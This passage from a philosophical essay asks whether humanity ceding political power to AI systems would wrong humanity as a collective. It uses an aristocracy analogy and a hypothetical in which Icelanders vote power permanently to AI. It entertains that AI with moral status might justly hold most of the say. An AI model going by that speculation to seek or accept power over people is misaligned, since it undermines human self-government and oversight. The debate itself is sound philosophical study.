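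The optimists also point to the European aristocracy, which lost much of its power during the Industrial Revolution although many individual aristocrats didn't become worse off. The example is useful because the aristocracy, unlike humanity, did govern. Its decline may have been bad for the aristocracy as a class, but hardly anyone thinks this was a reason to stop the Industrial Revolution, partly because aristocrats had held their power at other people's expense. Bales raises a similar possibility about AI. If AI systems had moral status and greatly outnumbered us, it might be just for them to have most of the say, though that wouldn't make it desirable to create such a world.

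### What would a harm to the group add?

A defender of collective harm needs a case that the other explanations don't cover. Suppose that all the Icelanders now alive vote to hand power permanently to AI systems. None of them minds losing a share in government, permanent safeguards prevent the AI systems from mistreating anyone, and Icelandic politics had become so petty that nothing of value is lost when it ends. Most people born later can't complain either, because they wouldn't have existed if the vote had gone differently (the non-identity problem).

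If the handover still wrongs someone, the obvious candidate is the Icelandic people, which existed before the vote and continues after it. Kwan's argument that a people's present members can't permanently give up its right to govern itself would then explain something that the rival accounts can't. But a defender of this view would have to show that self-government is good for a people in itself, and say how much that good counts against better hospitals. The case would be stronger if it also explained why a people's good should include self-government if its members' good no longer does.

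The argument is harder to make for humanity than for Iceland, because Iceland had a parliament to lose and humanity has only had the possibility of one. A defender of the argument would have to show either that humanity is already a subject whose good includes governing itself, or that something can be worse off because it never became a subject.
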